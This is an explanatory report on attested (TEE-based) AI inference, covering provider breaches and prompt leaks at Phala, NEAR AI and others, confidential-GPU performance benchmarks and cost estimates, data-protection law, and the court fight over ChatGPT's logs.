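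NEAR AI, the AI arm of the company behind the NEAR blockchain, sells a service for developers and a chatbot. It named the test version of the Brave web browser, the robotics company OpenMind and Phala as early customers, and said their platforms together served more than 100 million people. That figure measures the customers' reach and gives little indication of how many people used NEAR AI's models.

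### Resellers in the middle

As NEAR AI's customer list suggests, these companies also buy from one another. Phala's gateway can pass requests to NEAR AI, Tinfoil, Chutes and others, so its code has to check other companies' machines.

Venice added another company to the chain in March 2026, when it partnered with Phala. Bednar found that the gateway of Venice's encrypted service recorded whether the next machine had passed its check but did not reject machines that failed. Bednar also found that the service could not properly carry the instructions a model uses to operate other programs, so agent software, one of the main uses of current models, broke after a few exchanges.

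Using an aggregator weakens the guarantee further. OpenRouter, the best known, gives developers one account for many providers' models. According to the security company Dragos, every company along such a route can read the whole prompt and response (*Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter*, 2026). If the last company on the route uses a TEE, its staff may be unable to read the prompt, but OpenRouter's systems have already handled it in readable form.

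OpenRouter nevertheless provides the best public measure of the specialists' size. Miller (2026), in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*, calculates that providers using TEEs carry at most 0.5% of the roughly 25 trillion tokens that OpenRouter processes each day, or about 125 billion. Phala alone handled between 40 and 75 billion a day in the month before 11 November 2026, and OpenRouter supplied most of its traffic. These figures leave out direct sales and Apple's and Meta's systems, but they suggest that few developers choose a provider with a TEE when they can choose among many.

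### What fake credentials revealed about privacy promises

Most of OpenRouter's customers rely on providers' stated policies, and HD Moore, the chief research officer at Dragos, found a way to test those policies. Moore (2026), in *Three breaches, endless leaks*, describes sending AI services about two million prompts between July and November 2026, each containing a unique web link and fake login details for an empty AWS account. When someone tried to use one of these secrets, Moore could tell which prompt they had read, because each secret appeared in only one.

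The results showed that intruders had broken into three providers, none of which knew until the researchers told them. The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026) reports that the earliest breach began in mid-July and that one attacker seems to have compromised two of the providers. In the largest breach, the thief took every test request sent to the provider during several short periods in late October. Some of the requests in the other two breaches had a zero data retention (ZDR) setting, which does not stop an intruder from copying a prompt as it arrives.

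Some prompts leaked without a break-in. On one marketplace for inference, sellers attracted requests by offering the lowest prices, then logged the prompts. Another company quietly forwarded some of its customers' requests to that marketplace, and has since told Dragos that it stopped. Moore's method can only underestimate such leaks, because it misses anyone who copies a prompt without using the secrets in it.

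The researchers also found that a Chinese AI developer had opened the links in more than half of the test prompts sent to its models, including about two-thirds of those with a setting that forbade storage or data collection. Moore later identified the company as MiniMax. According to The Standard's *Data from Chinese AI firm MiniMax accessed by unidentified parties, researcher says*, MiniMax replied that its security system had stored links from prompts and automatically opened some to look for threats. It said it had deleted the stored links and had not kept full conversations.

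That explanation accounts for much of the activity, but not all of it. One link turned up in a workplace chat 24 days after the researchers had sent it in a prompt, and people in Beijing and Shanghai opened it. The Hacker News reports that the researchers had disclosed only the link's first eight characters, so whoever posted it was reading a stored copy of the full prompt. That is hard to reconcile with MiniMax's statement that it had not kept full conversations. MiniMax's account also does little to explain why someone tried to copy private code repositories mentioned in the prompts. Moore saw the problem only when a provider forwarded requests to MiniMax's own servers, not when other companies ran MiniMax's models themselves, so the cause was the server rather than the model.

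ENTER.CO's *OpenRouter expulsa a tres proveedores de IA por filtrar prompts* summarises the explanations that other providers then gave. Together AI said that an AI coding agent had exposed a login, which an outsider used to download stored prompt samples from June and July. Novita said that a routing mistake had sent some requests to MiniMax between May and November. Atlas Cloud, which had used MiniMax's Singapore data centres to keep its customers' data out of China, stopped forwarding requests to MiniMax and told customers to assume that any secrets they had sent were exposed.

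On 22 November, OpenRouter announced in *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) that it had removed three providers. It had also stopped treating 125 endpoints (each is one provider's access point for one model) as eligible for zero data retention (ZDR), some of them only as a precaution. OpenRouter said that the tests had found no breach of its own systems. It is now adapting Moore's method to keep testing providers.

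OpenRouter had not named the three removed providers by 1 December. ENTER.CO lists Together AI, Phala and Novita, but it may have mistaken OpenRouter's links to those three companies' public notices for a list of removals. Miller writes that the three were apparently Atlas Cloud, GMI Cloud and Phala. Phala is on both lists, and its traffic on OpenRouter stopped after 11 November.

In principle, these leaks make a good case for attested inference, because a provider could not have secretly stored samples or sent prompts to an unapproved server if customers had insisted on checking its software. But an intruder also read the prompts of customers of Phala, which sells attested inference.

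### The breaches at Phala and NEAR AI

Phala said that an attacker had compromised a server handling OpenRouter customers' requests to a DeepSeek model on 21 and 22 October, and possibly until 8 November. The attacker also obtained login details from the affected virtual machines. Miller attributes the breach to Phala's monitoring dashboard, which the TEE did not protect and the attacker used to get in, and to the server's developer mode, which bypassed the TEE's protections.

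Miller argues that the TEE should have stopped this attack if Phala had used it properly. A client that strictly checked the server's attestation should also have refused to send it a prompt. But these requests came through OpenRouter, whose customers could not check Phala's server directly. Phala also had an earlier warning from the developer Steve Phillips, who had reported similar problems with production traffic passing through software in a developer mode.

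This was Phala's second serious security incident of the year. In June, an attacker used a flaw in Phala's cloud service to alter other customers' confidential virtual machines, according to Phala's *Post-Mortem* (2026). Phala fixed the flaw and reversed the changes. In both cases the weakness was in the ordinary systems Phala used to manage its protected machines.

NEAR AI's TEE was working, but the software inside it was vulnerable. NEAR AI serves models with SGLang, an open-source program, and had not set a password for SGLang's administrative functions. Between 6 and 8 November, an attacker reached one of those functions through a second flaw, in NEAR AI's own software, and took control of a server. According to The Block's *NEAR AI says SGLang vulnerability exposed user account details in security breach* (2026), on 8 November the attacker could have watched the server process users'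 requests, including those in confidential mode.

The attacker also downloaded the account details of about 100 users and gained access to 18 AI agents and their chat histories on an older system outside the TEE. NEAR AI found no sign that the attacker had opened stored conversations from its chatbot. It fixed the flaw on all its servers, took the chatbot offline and said it would now examine the software around the TEE as rigorously as the TEE itself.

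NEAR AI acknowledged that confidential computing does not protect against a vulnerability in the software running inside it. The server was running exactly the software NEAR AI had published, so a customer could have spotted the danger only by reading that software and its settings.

### What volunteer reviewers saw and missed

The company teemoon, which makes an Android app for NEAR AI's service, has reviewed every software image that NEAR AI has released since July. In August it noted that the administrative functions had no password, and in September that only NEAR AI's own proxy stood between them and the internet. But it did not notice the two weaknesses used in the attack, which were that one of those functions could run an attacker's code and that the proxy had a flaw.

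NEAR AI could have prevented the attack by setting the missing password. Because it published its settings, teemoon was able to find the problem, but any attacker could also look for it. Publishing software makes a service safer only if the provider acts on what reviewers find before an attacker reads the same files.

Reviewers missed the main flaw in Venice's encryption for months. Venice's customers encrypt their prompts for a TEE at Phala, which encrypts the response with a key that the customer supplies. The security researcher KTibow found that this key is sent outside the encrypted part of the request and that Venice's server rewrites it. A dishonest Venice employee, or anyone who broke into its systems, could therefore replace it with their own key and read the responses. Since responses often repeat or reveal what the user wrote, this undermines much of Venice's promise that it cannot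 read its customers' conversations.

NEAR AI had designed this format, and Phala kept it for older connections. Volunteers had reviewed the same code four times since March without noticing the problem. Miller wrote one of these reviews and Bednar wrote two. In an August audit, Bednar traced the prompt from machine to machine and found several weaknesses. The flaw was in the response's return path, which was controlled by a reseller whose server the attestation did not cover.

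Professional audits of this software are rare. Miller knows of only one, a 2025 review by the company zkSecurity of dstack, an open-source framework that both Phala and NEAR AI use to run programs in TEEs. Miller also found no private inference provider with a bug bounty programme that covers this software. By contrast, Meta paid for two large reviews, which together produced 49 findings. ExpressVPN, a smaller company that sells a chatbot built on TEEs, also had its service tested by the German firm Cure53 (2026), whose findings included a weakness in how the system compared an administrator's password token.

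Volunteers can keep reviewing a service as it changes, an advantage over a single commissioned audit. The teemoon reviews covered dozens of successive releases, while NCC Group examined Meta's code at one point in its development. But volunteers choose what to look at, and providers have no obligation to answer them. Volunteers also tend to look for gaps in the attestation, which is a reasonable way to catch a dishonest provider but can miss mistakes in correctly attested software, and the NEAR AI attacker needed only such a mistake.

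## What attested inference costs to build and run

Part of the cost of attested inference grows with use, because a GPU in confidential mode usually generates fewer tokens per second, so the provider needs more GPUs to serve the same traffic. The rest is the engineering work of building the system, getting outsiders to check it and keeping it working, which costs roughly the same whether a service has a thousand users or a million. A small company such as NEAR AI has to do much of the same security work as Meta, but it has far fewer customers to pay for it. Researchers have measured the running cost many times, but companies have published very little about what they spend on engineering.

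### Where the slowdown comes from

Confidential mode barely slows the GPU's calculations. *The Serialized Bridge* (Yin and Wang, 2026), a paper by two Phala engineers, found that NVIDIA's B300, a Blackwell GPU, did the matrix arithmetic behind language models at 99.8% of its normal speed in this mode. NVIDIA protects data inside the GPU mainly by blocking outside access, not by encrypting every byte, so working on data already there takes almost no extra time. The slowdown comes from moving data and commands into the GPU and moving data between GPUs.

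A confidential virtual machine cannot let the GPU read its private memory directly, so it encrypts each piece of data and puts it in a shared area, from which the GPU copies and decrypts it. On the B300, this cut a single program's transfer speed from about 55 gigabytes a second to 11. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, the study by the company Confidential.ai, found that adding processor cores does not help, because only about one core at a time encrypts data for each GPU. Once a model is running, its weights stay on the GPU and these transfers are small, but loading it can be slow. With default software, Yin and Wang needed 287 seconds to load a model of 120 billion parameters. They cut this to about eight seconds by preparing several encrypted channels in advance and using them in parallel.

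Launching work on the GPU also takes longer in confidential mode, which encrypts the command the CPU sends for each small unit of work. Confidential.ai found that this added about 12 microseconds per launch to the usual three or four. A model needs many launches for every token, so the delays accumulate. In a test program with about 181 launches per step, confidential mode made each step 2.4 times slower. When the engineers recorded the whole step as one sequence that the GPU could replay, the slowdown shrank to 4%. Real serving software records only parts of each step, so it still has many separate launches, each with the added delay.

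Running a model too large for one GPU adds more overhead, because the GPUs have to encrypt the data they send each other. On four B200s, which are also Blackwell GPUs, encryption used 10–18% of the links' capacity and made short messages take about four times as long.

These costs reduce throughput (tokens generated per second) less when answers are long. A model first processes the whole prompt, and when several GPUs share that work, they exchange a lot of encrypted data before the first word appears. The model then generates the answer one token at a time, with little traffic for each. In Confidential.ai's tests of a large model on eight GPUs, throughput fell by 14.4% with 256-token answers but by only 1.1% with 2,048-token answers. Those were single runs, and repeated runs at the longer length showed a loss closer to 3%.

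Large models often benefit for a similar reason. Each step takes longer, so a fixed delay per launch is a smaller share of it, and processing many requests together spreads the delay further. But Yin and Wang measured losses of about 25–28% with default software on two mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their weights for each token and move small pieces of data at every step. Longer prompts can raise or lower the loss, depending on how the model is split across the GPUs. In one of Confidential.ai's tests, the GPUs combined their results within each layer, and the loss rose from 9% to 14.5% as prompts grew from about 4,000 to 32,000 tokens. With a different model, split so that the GPUs exchanged less data, the loss fell from 11% to 2%.

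### What the benchmarks found

NVIDIA published its own measurements in 2026 and advertised that confidential mode keeps up to 98% of normal performance. It ran Qwen3.5-397B, a large open-weight model, on a B300 server with Intel's TDX, with confidential mode on and off. The tests used 1,024-token answers, prompts of 1,024 or 8,192 tokens, and 4 to 256 simultaneous requests. Confidential mode reduced throughput by 1.0% to 7.5% across the 14 combinations of prompt length and request count, and only two lost 2% or less. The largest loss came with the shorter prompts and 128 simultaneous requests.

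NVIDIA sells these GPUs, and its test left out some unfavourable conditions. The test used SGLang, the serving program NEAR AI also uses, with changes designed for confidential mode. It did not cover short answers, where Confidential.ai found the largest losses on a tuned system. NVIDIA says it measured the delay before the first token but gives no figures for it.

Three groups with less of a stake in the result tested the older H100. Chrapek, Copik and colleagues at ETH Zurich ran a small Llama model on a rented Azure machine in *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025). Intel supplied hardware for other parts of their study. Wang, Waqas and Smith tested two models on Google Cloud for Anonym, a part of Mozilla, in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026). Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues at the University of Murcia and IBM tested a much harder case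 in *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* (2025). They made one GPU serve three models in turn, so it had to load a model through the slow encrypted channel at every switch.

| Test | GPU | Conditions | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA | B300 | Large model, adapted software | 1.0–7.5% |
| Confidential.ai | B200 | Large model, adapted software, long answers | 1.5–3% |
| Yin and Wang | B300 | Default software, light traffic | 1.1% |
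| Yin and Wang | B300 | Default software, heavy traffic | 13–28% |
| Chrapek and colleagues | H100 | Small model | 4–8% |
| Wang and colleagues | H100 | Two models at fixed request rates | 15% and 17.5% |
| Martínez Ibarra and colleagues | H100 | Three models swapped in and out | 31–41% |

The table expresses every loss as a share of normal throughput, so some figures differ from the published ones. Wang and colleagues, for example, report gaps of 17.7% and 21.1%, but they divide by the throughput of the slower, confidential mode.

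The software explains much of the variation. Serving programs usually copy data in the background while the GPU works on the next step, but confidential mode makes the program wait for each copy to finish. On one model, Yin and Wang reduced the loss from 21.5% to 9.2% by turning off this default setting in vLLM, a popular serving program. A longer patch raised throughput to 92% of normal under heavy load. They write in their abstract that it recovered up to 92% of the gap, but their figures show it closed about half. They had to return the B300 before they could repeat the test.

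Confidential.ai found a larger effect on a single GPU. In confidential mode, the standard version of SGLang lost 34–39% of its throughput, while a patched version running another model lost less than 1%. In June 2026 the main serving programs did not include these patches by default, so a provider who turned on confidential mode with unpatched software could easily lose ten times more throughput than advertised.

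The low figures for Blackwell therefore seem achievable, but they come from companies that sell the chips or services built on them, and none of the three outside groups tested Blackwell. Wang and colleagues advise operators of similar H100 systems to start with 15–25% spare capacity and then measure their own traffic. The larger model they tested reached its limit at about 32 simultaneous requests in confidential mode and about 40 without it, so a test under light load would have underestimated the number of GPUs needed.

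In the same tests, the average delay before the first token, which throughput does not measure, rose by 22% for the smaller model and 28% for the larger one. This delay matters more to someone using a voice assistant than to a company summarising documents overnight.

### A worked example

If confidential mode reduces throughput by a fraction *o*, the fleet has to grow by a factor of 1/(1 − *o*) to handle the same load. A service that needed 1,000 ordinary GPUs would need 1,021 at a 2% loss, 1,112 at a 10% loss, and 1,213 at the 17.5% loss that Wang and colleagues measured for their larger model.

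A cloud company may also charge more for a confidential GPU. If the premium is a fraction *p* of the normal price and the GPU loses a fraction *o* of its throughput, each token costs (1 + *p*)/(1 − *o*) times as much to serve. For example, an assumed premium of 5% and a throughput loss of 2% raise the cost by about 7% (1.05/0.98), mostly because of the premium.

The engineering cost behaves differently because the provider divides it among all the tokens it serves. Suppose that ordinary inference costs $1 per million tokens and that the provider spends $3 million a year on specialist engineers, audits and maintenance. Both numbers are assumptions, since providers have not published theirs. With the same 5% premium and 2% loss, the extra cost per million tokens would be:

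| Tokens served per day | Extra running cost | Engineering cost | Total extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 billion | $0.07 | $0.82 | $0.89 |
| 100 billion | $0.07 | $0.08 | $0.15 |
| 1 trillion | $0.07 | $0.01 | $0.08 |

Engineering and the extra GPUs cost the same at about 115 billion tokens a day. Below that, engineering costs more. Miller estimated at most 125 billion tokens a day for all the TEE providers on OpenRouter together, so under these assumptions most specialist providers would spend more on engineering than on extra GPUs, unless they have large direct sales. Apple or Google could spread even a much larger engineering budget over so many requests that it would add very little to each.

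A CPU is sometimes cheaper than a confidential GPU for running a small model. Chrapek and colleagues compared confidential GPUs with Intel processors that ran the whole model inside a TEE, using Google Cloud's discounted prices for spare capacity. For a seven-billion-parameter model handling one short request at a time, the GPU cost up to twice as much per token. The CPU's price advantage disappeared at about 128 simultaneous requests or with longer prompts. A hospital that uses a small model a few times an hour might therefore save money with a CPU, but the operator of a busy chatbot would not.

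### Building and maintaining the service

A provider that wants outsiders to check its software needs reproducible builds, which means fixing the version of every compiler and library and removing anything that varies from one build to the next, such as timestamps. It has to do this for software that changes often and includes drivers from other companies. Even Meta had not fully managed it by its 2025 audits. Outside reviews add to the cost, and NCC Group's reviews of Meta's and Google's systems each took at least 100 person-days.

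Faults are harder to diagnose when engineers cannot log in or read detailed logs. By default, Google stops data from leaving Private AI Compute through logs or crash files. To learn how people use its features, Google runs a separate protected system that processes individual records and releases only anonymous statistics.

Confidential mode also disables some of the GPU's diagnostic tools, because detailed timings could reveal secrets. Confidential.ai's engineers found that one standard GPU timer could report negative durations. SGLang relies on a library that times several versions of a calculation and picks the fastest, so the faulty timer could make it pick a slower one. Developers fixed this by using a different clock. An early test also seemed to show a 16% performance loss when the real loss was 2%, because previous tests had left the GPU in a bad state. After that, the engineers restarted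 the system before every measurement.

Updates create continuing work, because each one gives clients a new measurement to check. In *operationalizing confidential computing verifiable attestation in practice*, CENSUS, a security firm that works in this field, lists what a client's checking software has to interpret. The list includes the signatures, the combined CPU and GPU evidence, the chip makers' certificates, the firmware versions and the approved measurements of the provider's own programs. A change in any of these can break the check or make it pass when it should not.

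Some of the usual ways of saving money are also harder to use. Many requests begin with the same text, such as long instructions, and a provider can process that text once and reuse the result for everyone. But a customer who sends a guess and gets an unusually fast response can infer that someone else recently sent the same words. This leak is another side channel, and encryption does not prevent it. *LLMs in Cloud* (2026), a survey of how companies run language models, concludes that providers must keep these stored results separate for each customer and disguise differences in timing. The provider then has to process the same text again for each customer.

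Confidential mode can also slow the reuse of a customer's own cache. Providers often move a cache from the GPU to cheaper CPU memory and bring it back when the customer returns. In one of Yin and Wang's tests, confidential mode more than doubled the delay before the first token when the GPU had to fetch the cache from CPU memory. Turning off the same vLLM setting removed nearly all of the added delay.

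Processing many requests in one batch reduces the overhead. In tests by Chrapek and colleagues, it fell from about 7.5% to 4.4% as batches and prompts grew. A service has fewer requests to combine if it has few users or if, like Cohere's Model Vault, it gives each customer separate hardware.

Large services also prefer to process prompts on one group of servers and generate answers on another, because the two jobs suit different settings. This requires fast transfers between servers, but confidential mode blocks the direct network path between their GPUs, so the data has to pass through both servers' CPUs. Chrapek and colleagues say this limits the speed on H100 systems to about 3 gigabytes a second, compared with 40 normally. A newer standard called TDISP would let a GPU or network card exchange data directly with a confidential virtual machine, but Confidential.ai said in June 2026 that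 hardware and driver support was not yet shipping for the system it tested.

### Scarce capacity and unsuitable chips

A provider also has to find enough confidential GPUs. In September 2025, Chrapek and colleagues found that only Azure and Google Cloud rented out confidential H100s for production use. Google's version had only one GPU per machine, which is too small for the largest models. Google Cloud also offers confidential versions of its G4 machines, which the company Vertebrae uses to process its customers' work discussions. Apple's use of NVIDIA's confidential Blackwell GPUs for Private Cloud Compute adds a very large buyer to this market. OpenAI needs more capacity before it can expand Private Inference.

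Newer hardware wastes less GPU capacity. On H100 servers with several GPUs, one customer usually got all of them. A B300 server can divide its eight GPUs into groups of one, two, four or eight, though a model that needs three GPUs still takes up four. Yin and Wang ran two customers' groups side by side on one server, each with protected links between its GPUs. They also found a gap in the customer's attestation, which does not cover the program on the host that sets up those links.

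Most of the alternatives to NVIDIA offer less protection. elsiejang1, in *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, surveyed the public documentation in early 2026 and found built-in confidential computing only on NVIDIA's GPUs:

- AMD's Instinct GPUs can connect to an AMD processor's TEE over an encrypted link, but they have no TEE of their own, so the protection depends on the CPU and the link.
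- Amazon's Trainium and Inferentia chips run on servers that can attest their software before they decrypt a model's weights. The chips themselves have no documented memory encryption comparable to NVIDIA's protection.
- Google's newest TPU can verify its own firmware as it starts, but Google had not documented memory encryption on the chip.

In October 2025, a Google representative told a workshop that TPUs did not yet support confidential computing on the chip, and that the company might plan to add it if demand grew. A month later, Google launched Private AI Compute on TPUs, using a hardened platform that it called comparable to a TEE. Both can be true if the protection comes mostly from the locked-down servers around the chip. Google could take this route because it designs both the chips and the servers, but a company that rents TPUs could not build the same system.

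OpenAI will face this choice with Jalapeño, the inference chip it designed with the chip maker Broadcom. OpenAI (2026) announced the chip in June, planned to begin using it by the end of the year, and expects much better performance per watt than current leading chips. The announcement does not mention a TEE, attestation or memory encryption. The chip may have some of these features, but until OpenAI documents them, customers have no reason to assume it can run attested inference.

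Giving up their own cheaper chips may cost the large companies more than the slowdown does. Suppose a company's own chip could serve a token for 30% less than an ordinary NVIDIA GPU (another assumed figure). Moving that request to a confidential NVIDIA GPU with a 2% loss would raise its cost by about 46%, nearly all of it from giving up the cheaper chip. The benchmarks don't measure the cost of switching chips, because they compare each GPU only with itself. The company could avoid this cost by adding a TEE to its next chip, but new chips take time to design. NVIDIA began its own research about six years before the October 2025 workshop, because one customer had asked for it.

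### Shared open software

Companies can avoid some of the engineering, including inventing a protocol, by using OpenPCC. Mortensen (2025) presented it in *Introducing OpenPCC* as an open standard modelled on the idea behind Apple's system, with working code that anyone may use and adapt. Besides keeping prompts encrypted, it specifies how to hide who sent them, including from someone who studies payments or the timing of requests. Mortensen's company, Confident Security, also sells the technology as a hosted service, which had a waiting list at launch. Adopters of OpenPCC still have to supply the servers, run the models and keep the software up to date.

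The framework dstack starts confidential virtual machines from a common system image and connects GPUs to them. On the B300, it also reserves a group of GPUs and checks that their links work before the machine starts. Phala and NEAR AI both build on dstack, so an improvement to it can help several providers.

Larger software companies are trying to fit TEEs into the tools that businesses already use. Kubernetes, the standard system for managing programs across many servers, needs extra software to handle attestation and encryption keys for TEEs. Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* (2025) describes work with Tinfoil on an open-source layer that automatically creates the protected machine, checks it and delivers the keys, so developers don't need to be hardware experts. Red Hat presented this as experimental work, not a supported product. NVIDIA publishes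 a similar design that runs existing Kubernetes programs inside confidential virtual machines without rewriting them.

If shared software cut the engineering cost in the worked example from $3 million to $1 million a year, engineering and running costs would be equal at about 38 billion tokens a day instead of 115 billion. A much smaller company could then afford to enter the market. But a flaw in common code or a common format can affect everyone who uses it, as the flaw in Venice's encryption showed. Shared code also helps little if a provider sets it up badly, as NEAR AI did with SGLang.

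### Whether cost is the main barrier

The best survey evidence suggests that buyers worry more about expertise than speed. *Unlocking the Future of Data Security* (Bues, 2025) reports on a July 2025 survey of 600 IT leaders by the research firm IDC. When asked about the main challenges or risks of adopting confidential computing, 84.5% chose the difficulty of validating attestation, 77.7% its status as a niche technology with little proof, and 74.7% a lack of skilled staff. Only 21.3% chose reduced performance.

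The survey doesn't show how much price matters, because price was not among the listed answers. Only 0.2% of respondents chose "other", but people rarely use that option to raise a missing topic. The survey also covered confidential computing in general, not AI inference, and its funder, the Confidential Computing Consortium, promotes the technology. Still, the most common answers describe work that costs money. A company without skilled staff can hire them or buy a finished service, so the reported lack of skills is partly a problem of fixed costs.

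Cost is most convincing as a barrier for small providers, which have few tokens over which to spread the engineering expense, and for companies that depend on chips without a TEE. It explains less about customers' decisions. Cohere charges nothing extra for its Encrypted tier, so its customers have no reason to refuse it on price, although Cohere may be absorbing a cost it will later pass on.

Meta has already paid to build Private Processing, which it uses for Incognito Chat. If engineering cost were the main obstacle to wider use, Meta could now move its ordinary chatbot onto the same system for little more than the price of extra GPUs, but it has kept the two separate. One possible reason is that it may use conversations with the ordinary chatbot to improve its models, which it could not do in the same way if it could not read them. Another is that it may not have enough confidential GPUs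 to move everyone. Meta has not said which reason matters more.

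## Laws, courts and regulated customers

No general law in the European Union or the United States appears to require companies to use attested inference for their AI services, but law can encourage it indirectly. A rule may reward its use, for example by excusing a company from part of its duty to report a data breach. A company may adopt it to have less to hand over in a lawsuit. A bank or hospital may also write its own legal duties into its contract with an AI provider. The public evidence is clearest for pressure from regulated customers, but in the best-known case that pressure led Anthropic to build a product without attestation.

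### What the rules require

Privacy and security rules usually set how well a company must protect data but let the company choose the technology. Many expect companies to encrypt stored and transmitted data, but few mention data in use, meaning data that a program is processing.

| Rule | Requirement for data in use | Does it cover AI inference? |
|---|---|---|
| General Data Protection Regulation, GDPR (EU) | Security suited to the risk, given the cost and the state of the art | Yes, if the prompt contains personal data |
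| HIPAA Security Rule (US health data) | General safeguards; its encryption provisions concern stored and transmitted data | Yes, if a hospital or insurer sends patient data |
| Digital Operational Resilience Act, DORA (EU finance) | Encryption where necessary, or a separated and protected environment, or equivalent measures | Yes, if a financial firm sends its data to an AI service |
| Specification for Germany's electronic patient record | A TEE that shuts out the operator | Only inside the record system |

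The GDPR requires companies to consider the state of the art when they choose security measures and design products, so its standard rises as technology improves. A regulator could one day argue that an ordinary server is not good enough for medical questions, and the argument would be stronger because TEEs slow newer GPUs only slightly. No regulator has prominently argued this. Britain's data protection authority, which enforces a national version of the GDPR, described TEEs in 2023 guidance as one way to help meet these duties, but it also warned about side-channel attacks and left the decision to each company.

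DORA comes closest to requiring the hardware that attested inference uses. It has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025, and its technical standards require them to set rules for encrypting data in use "where necessary". A confidential virtual machine would satisfy this, but a well-isolated ordinary server might too, and the standards do not require a firm to check an attestation. DORA also gives financial firms the right to inspect and audit suppliers of their most important functions, so a bank might find it easier to approve a provider that publishes its software. American bank regulators issued guidance in 2023 that covers suppliers from selection to the end of the contract, but it does not prescribe confidential hardware or attestation.

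The clearest mandate for a TEE is in German health care. Gematik, Germany's digital health agency, writes the specification for the electronic patient record that health insurers provide to their members. The record system must process readable data inside a TEE, so that technical controls prevent the operator's staff from seeing it. But if a doctor copies a document from the record into a separate AI service, only ordinary privacy law, professional secrecy rules and the service's contract protect it there.

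### Rules that reward sealed data

Under the GDPR, a company does not have to tell the people affected by a breach if encryption made their data unintelligible to the intruder. Attested inference could let a company use this exemption when an intruder takes over a server's hypervisor but finds only encrypted memory. This would not have helped NEAR AI, because its attacker controlled the software inside the TEE.

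HIPAA offers less, because a provider could not count on its breach notification exemption for a prompt in a server's memory. The exemption covers properly encrypted health data, but the official guidance on what qualifies concentrates on stored and transmitted data. The US health department also treats a cloud company that holds only encrypted patient records as a "business associate", which must sign a HIPAA contract, even if the company has no key. A provider of attested inference should expect the same. Anthropic also uses HIPAA contracts, and allows customers who have signed one to use its strongest models only in certain configurations.

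Attested inference could bring a larger benefit under the rules on sending personal data abroad. In 2021 the European Data Protection Board, which coordinates the EU's privacy regulators, considered transfers to a cloud company that needs readable data and is subject to excessive government surveillance. The board could not envisage a technical measure that would make such transfers acceptable, but it did not rule out that future technology might remove the need for readable access. Attested inference is an obvious candidate, although the software inside the TEE can still read the prompt. A 2023 agreement between the EU and the United States has made the question less urgent, because certified American companies can now receive European data without such a measure.

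Customers also worry about what a foreign government could demand. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, American providers must produce data in their possession, custody or control, wherever they store it. The act does not require them to be able to decrypt it, so a provider that has only encrypted prompts can hand over little that is readable. France's SecNumCloud certification, which French authorities use for sensitive cloud services, addresses the same concern by restricting foreign ownership of the provider, a condition an American company could not meet with better encryption.

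Encryption also does not guarantee that a service will continue. In June 2026 the US government directed Anthropic to suspend foreign access to its Mythos and Fable 5 models because of security concerns. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Faces More Scrutiny Ahead Of IPO* reports that European and Indian leaders renewed their calls for sovereign AI in response. It adds that JPMorgan removed Claude from the models available to its Hong Kong staff because of wording in Anthropic's licence. A government that fears losing access has more reason to run an open-weight model at home than to buy attested inference from abroad.

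### The fight over ChatGPT's logs

The main example of legal exposure is the copyright suit The New York Times filed against OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 for using millions of its articles to build their AI products. Other publishers and authors brought similar cases, and National Law Review (2026) counts 16 lawsuits in the combined proceedings in New York. The publishers wanted ChatGPT's past answers because these could show how often it reproduced their articles.

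OpenAI normally erases a chat within 30 days after a user deletes it. In May 2025 Ona Wang, the magistrate judge handling the evidence disputes, ordered it to preserve all output logs it would otherwise delete. OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) says the order covered the free and individual paid versions of ChatGPT, its Team plan, and ordinary use of the developer service, but not the Enterprise and Edu versions. Business customers with zero data retention (ZDR) in their contracts were also unaffected, because OpenAI had stored nothing of theirs to preserve.

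OpenAI's duty to preserve new chats ended on 26 September 2025. Under the *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, 2025), OpenAI agreed to keep what it had already preserved, except for requests from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. It also agreed to continue preserving logs from accounts linked to website domains that the publishers had listed, wherever the accounts' users were.

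Meanwhile, the publishers were asking for the chats themselves. They first wanted 1.4 billion, according to OpenAI, but the dispute narrowed to a random sample of 20 million consumer chats from December 2022 to November 2024. OpenAI offered to search the sample and hand over only the chats that seemed relevant, but the publishers refused. Wang ordered OpenAI to produce the whole sample with identifying details removed. In *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*, OpenAI complains that both Wang and the Times relied on Anthropic's willingness to produce five million of its users' conversations in a different case.

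District judge Sidney Stein upheld the decision on 5 January 2026. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Turn Over 20 Million ChatGPT Logs, Judge Affirms* (2026), he found that Wang had adequately weighed users' privacy against the relevance of the logs. OpenAI complied. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reported that in March Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs. These logs dated from before OpenAI installed a filter to stop ChatGPT from reproducing protected text.

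In July 2026 the publishers, filing as News Plaintiffs (2026), accused OpenAI of deleting or compressing billions of conversations, and of continuing to delete logs after the preservation order. They also alleged that OpenAI had misled the court about its ability to search its data. They asked the court to tell the jury that the logs contained, or would have contained, substantial copying of their work. An OpenAI spokesperson called the allegations "blatantly false" in the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI faces sanctions bid* (2026). In August OpenAI formally opposed the sanctions motion and denied violating the order (Moreno, 2026, *OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL*). As of early November, the court had not ruled on the main question, whether copyright law allowed OpenAI to train on the articles.

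### What sealed processing would have changed

The preservation order did not cover customers with zero data retention (ZDR), although their only protection was a contract. They were excluded because OpenAI had no copy of their data, whether or not they could verify this. Attestation would have given them evidence that OpenAI was keeping its promise, but it would not have improved their position under this order.

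Running the model in a TEE would not have protected ordinary ChatGPT users' chats from a court order. ChatGPT saves conversations for people to return to, and a court can demand the saved copies. OpenAI would also have had to encrypt the history with keys that only users' devices held. Axios' *OpenAI weighs encryption for temporary chats* (2025) reported that Sam Altman was considering encryption for chats that OpenAI does not save to a user's history, and that extending it to all of ChatGPT would be harder because features such as long-term memory need access to users' data. Even if only users held the keys, a court could order an individual to produce their own chats, but the publishers could hardly have collected 20 million that way.

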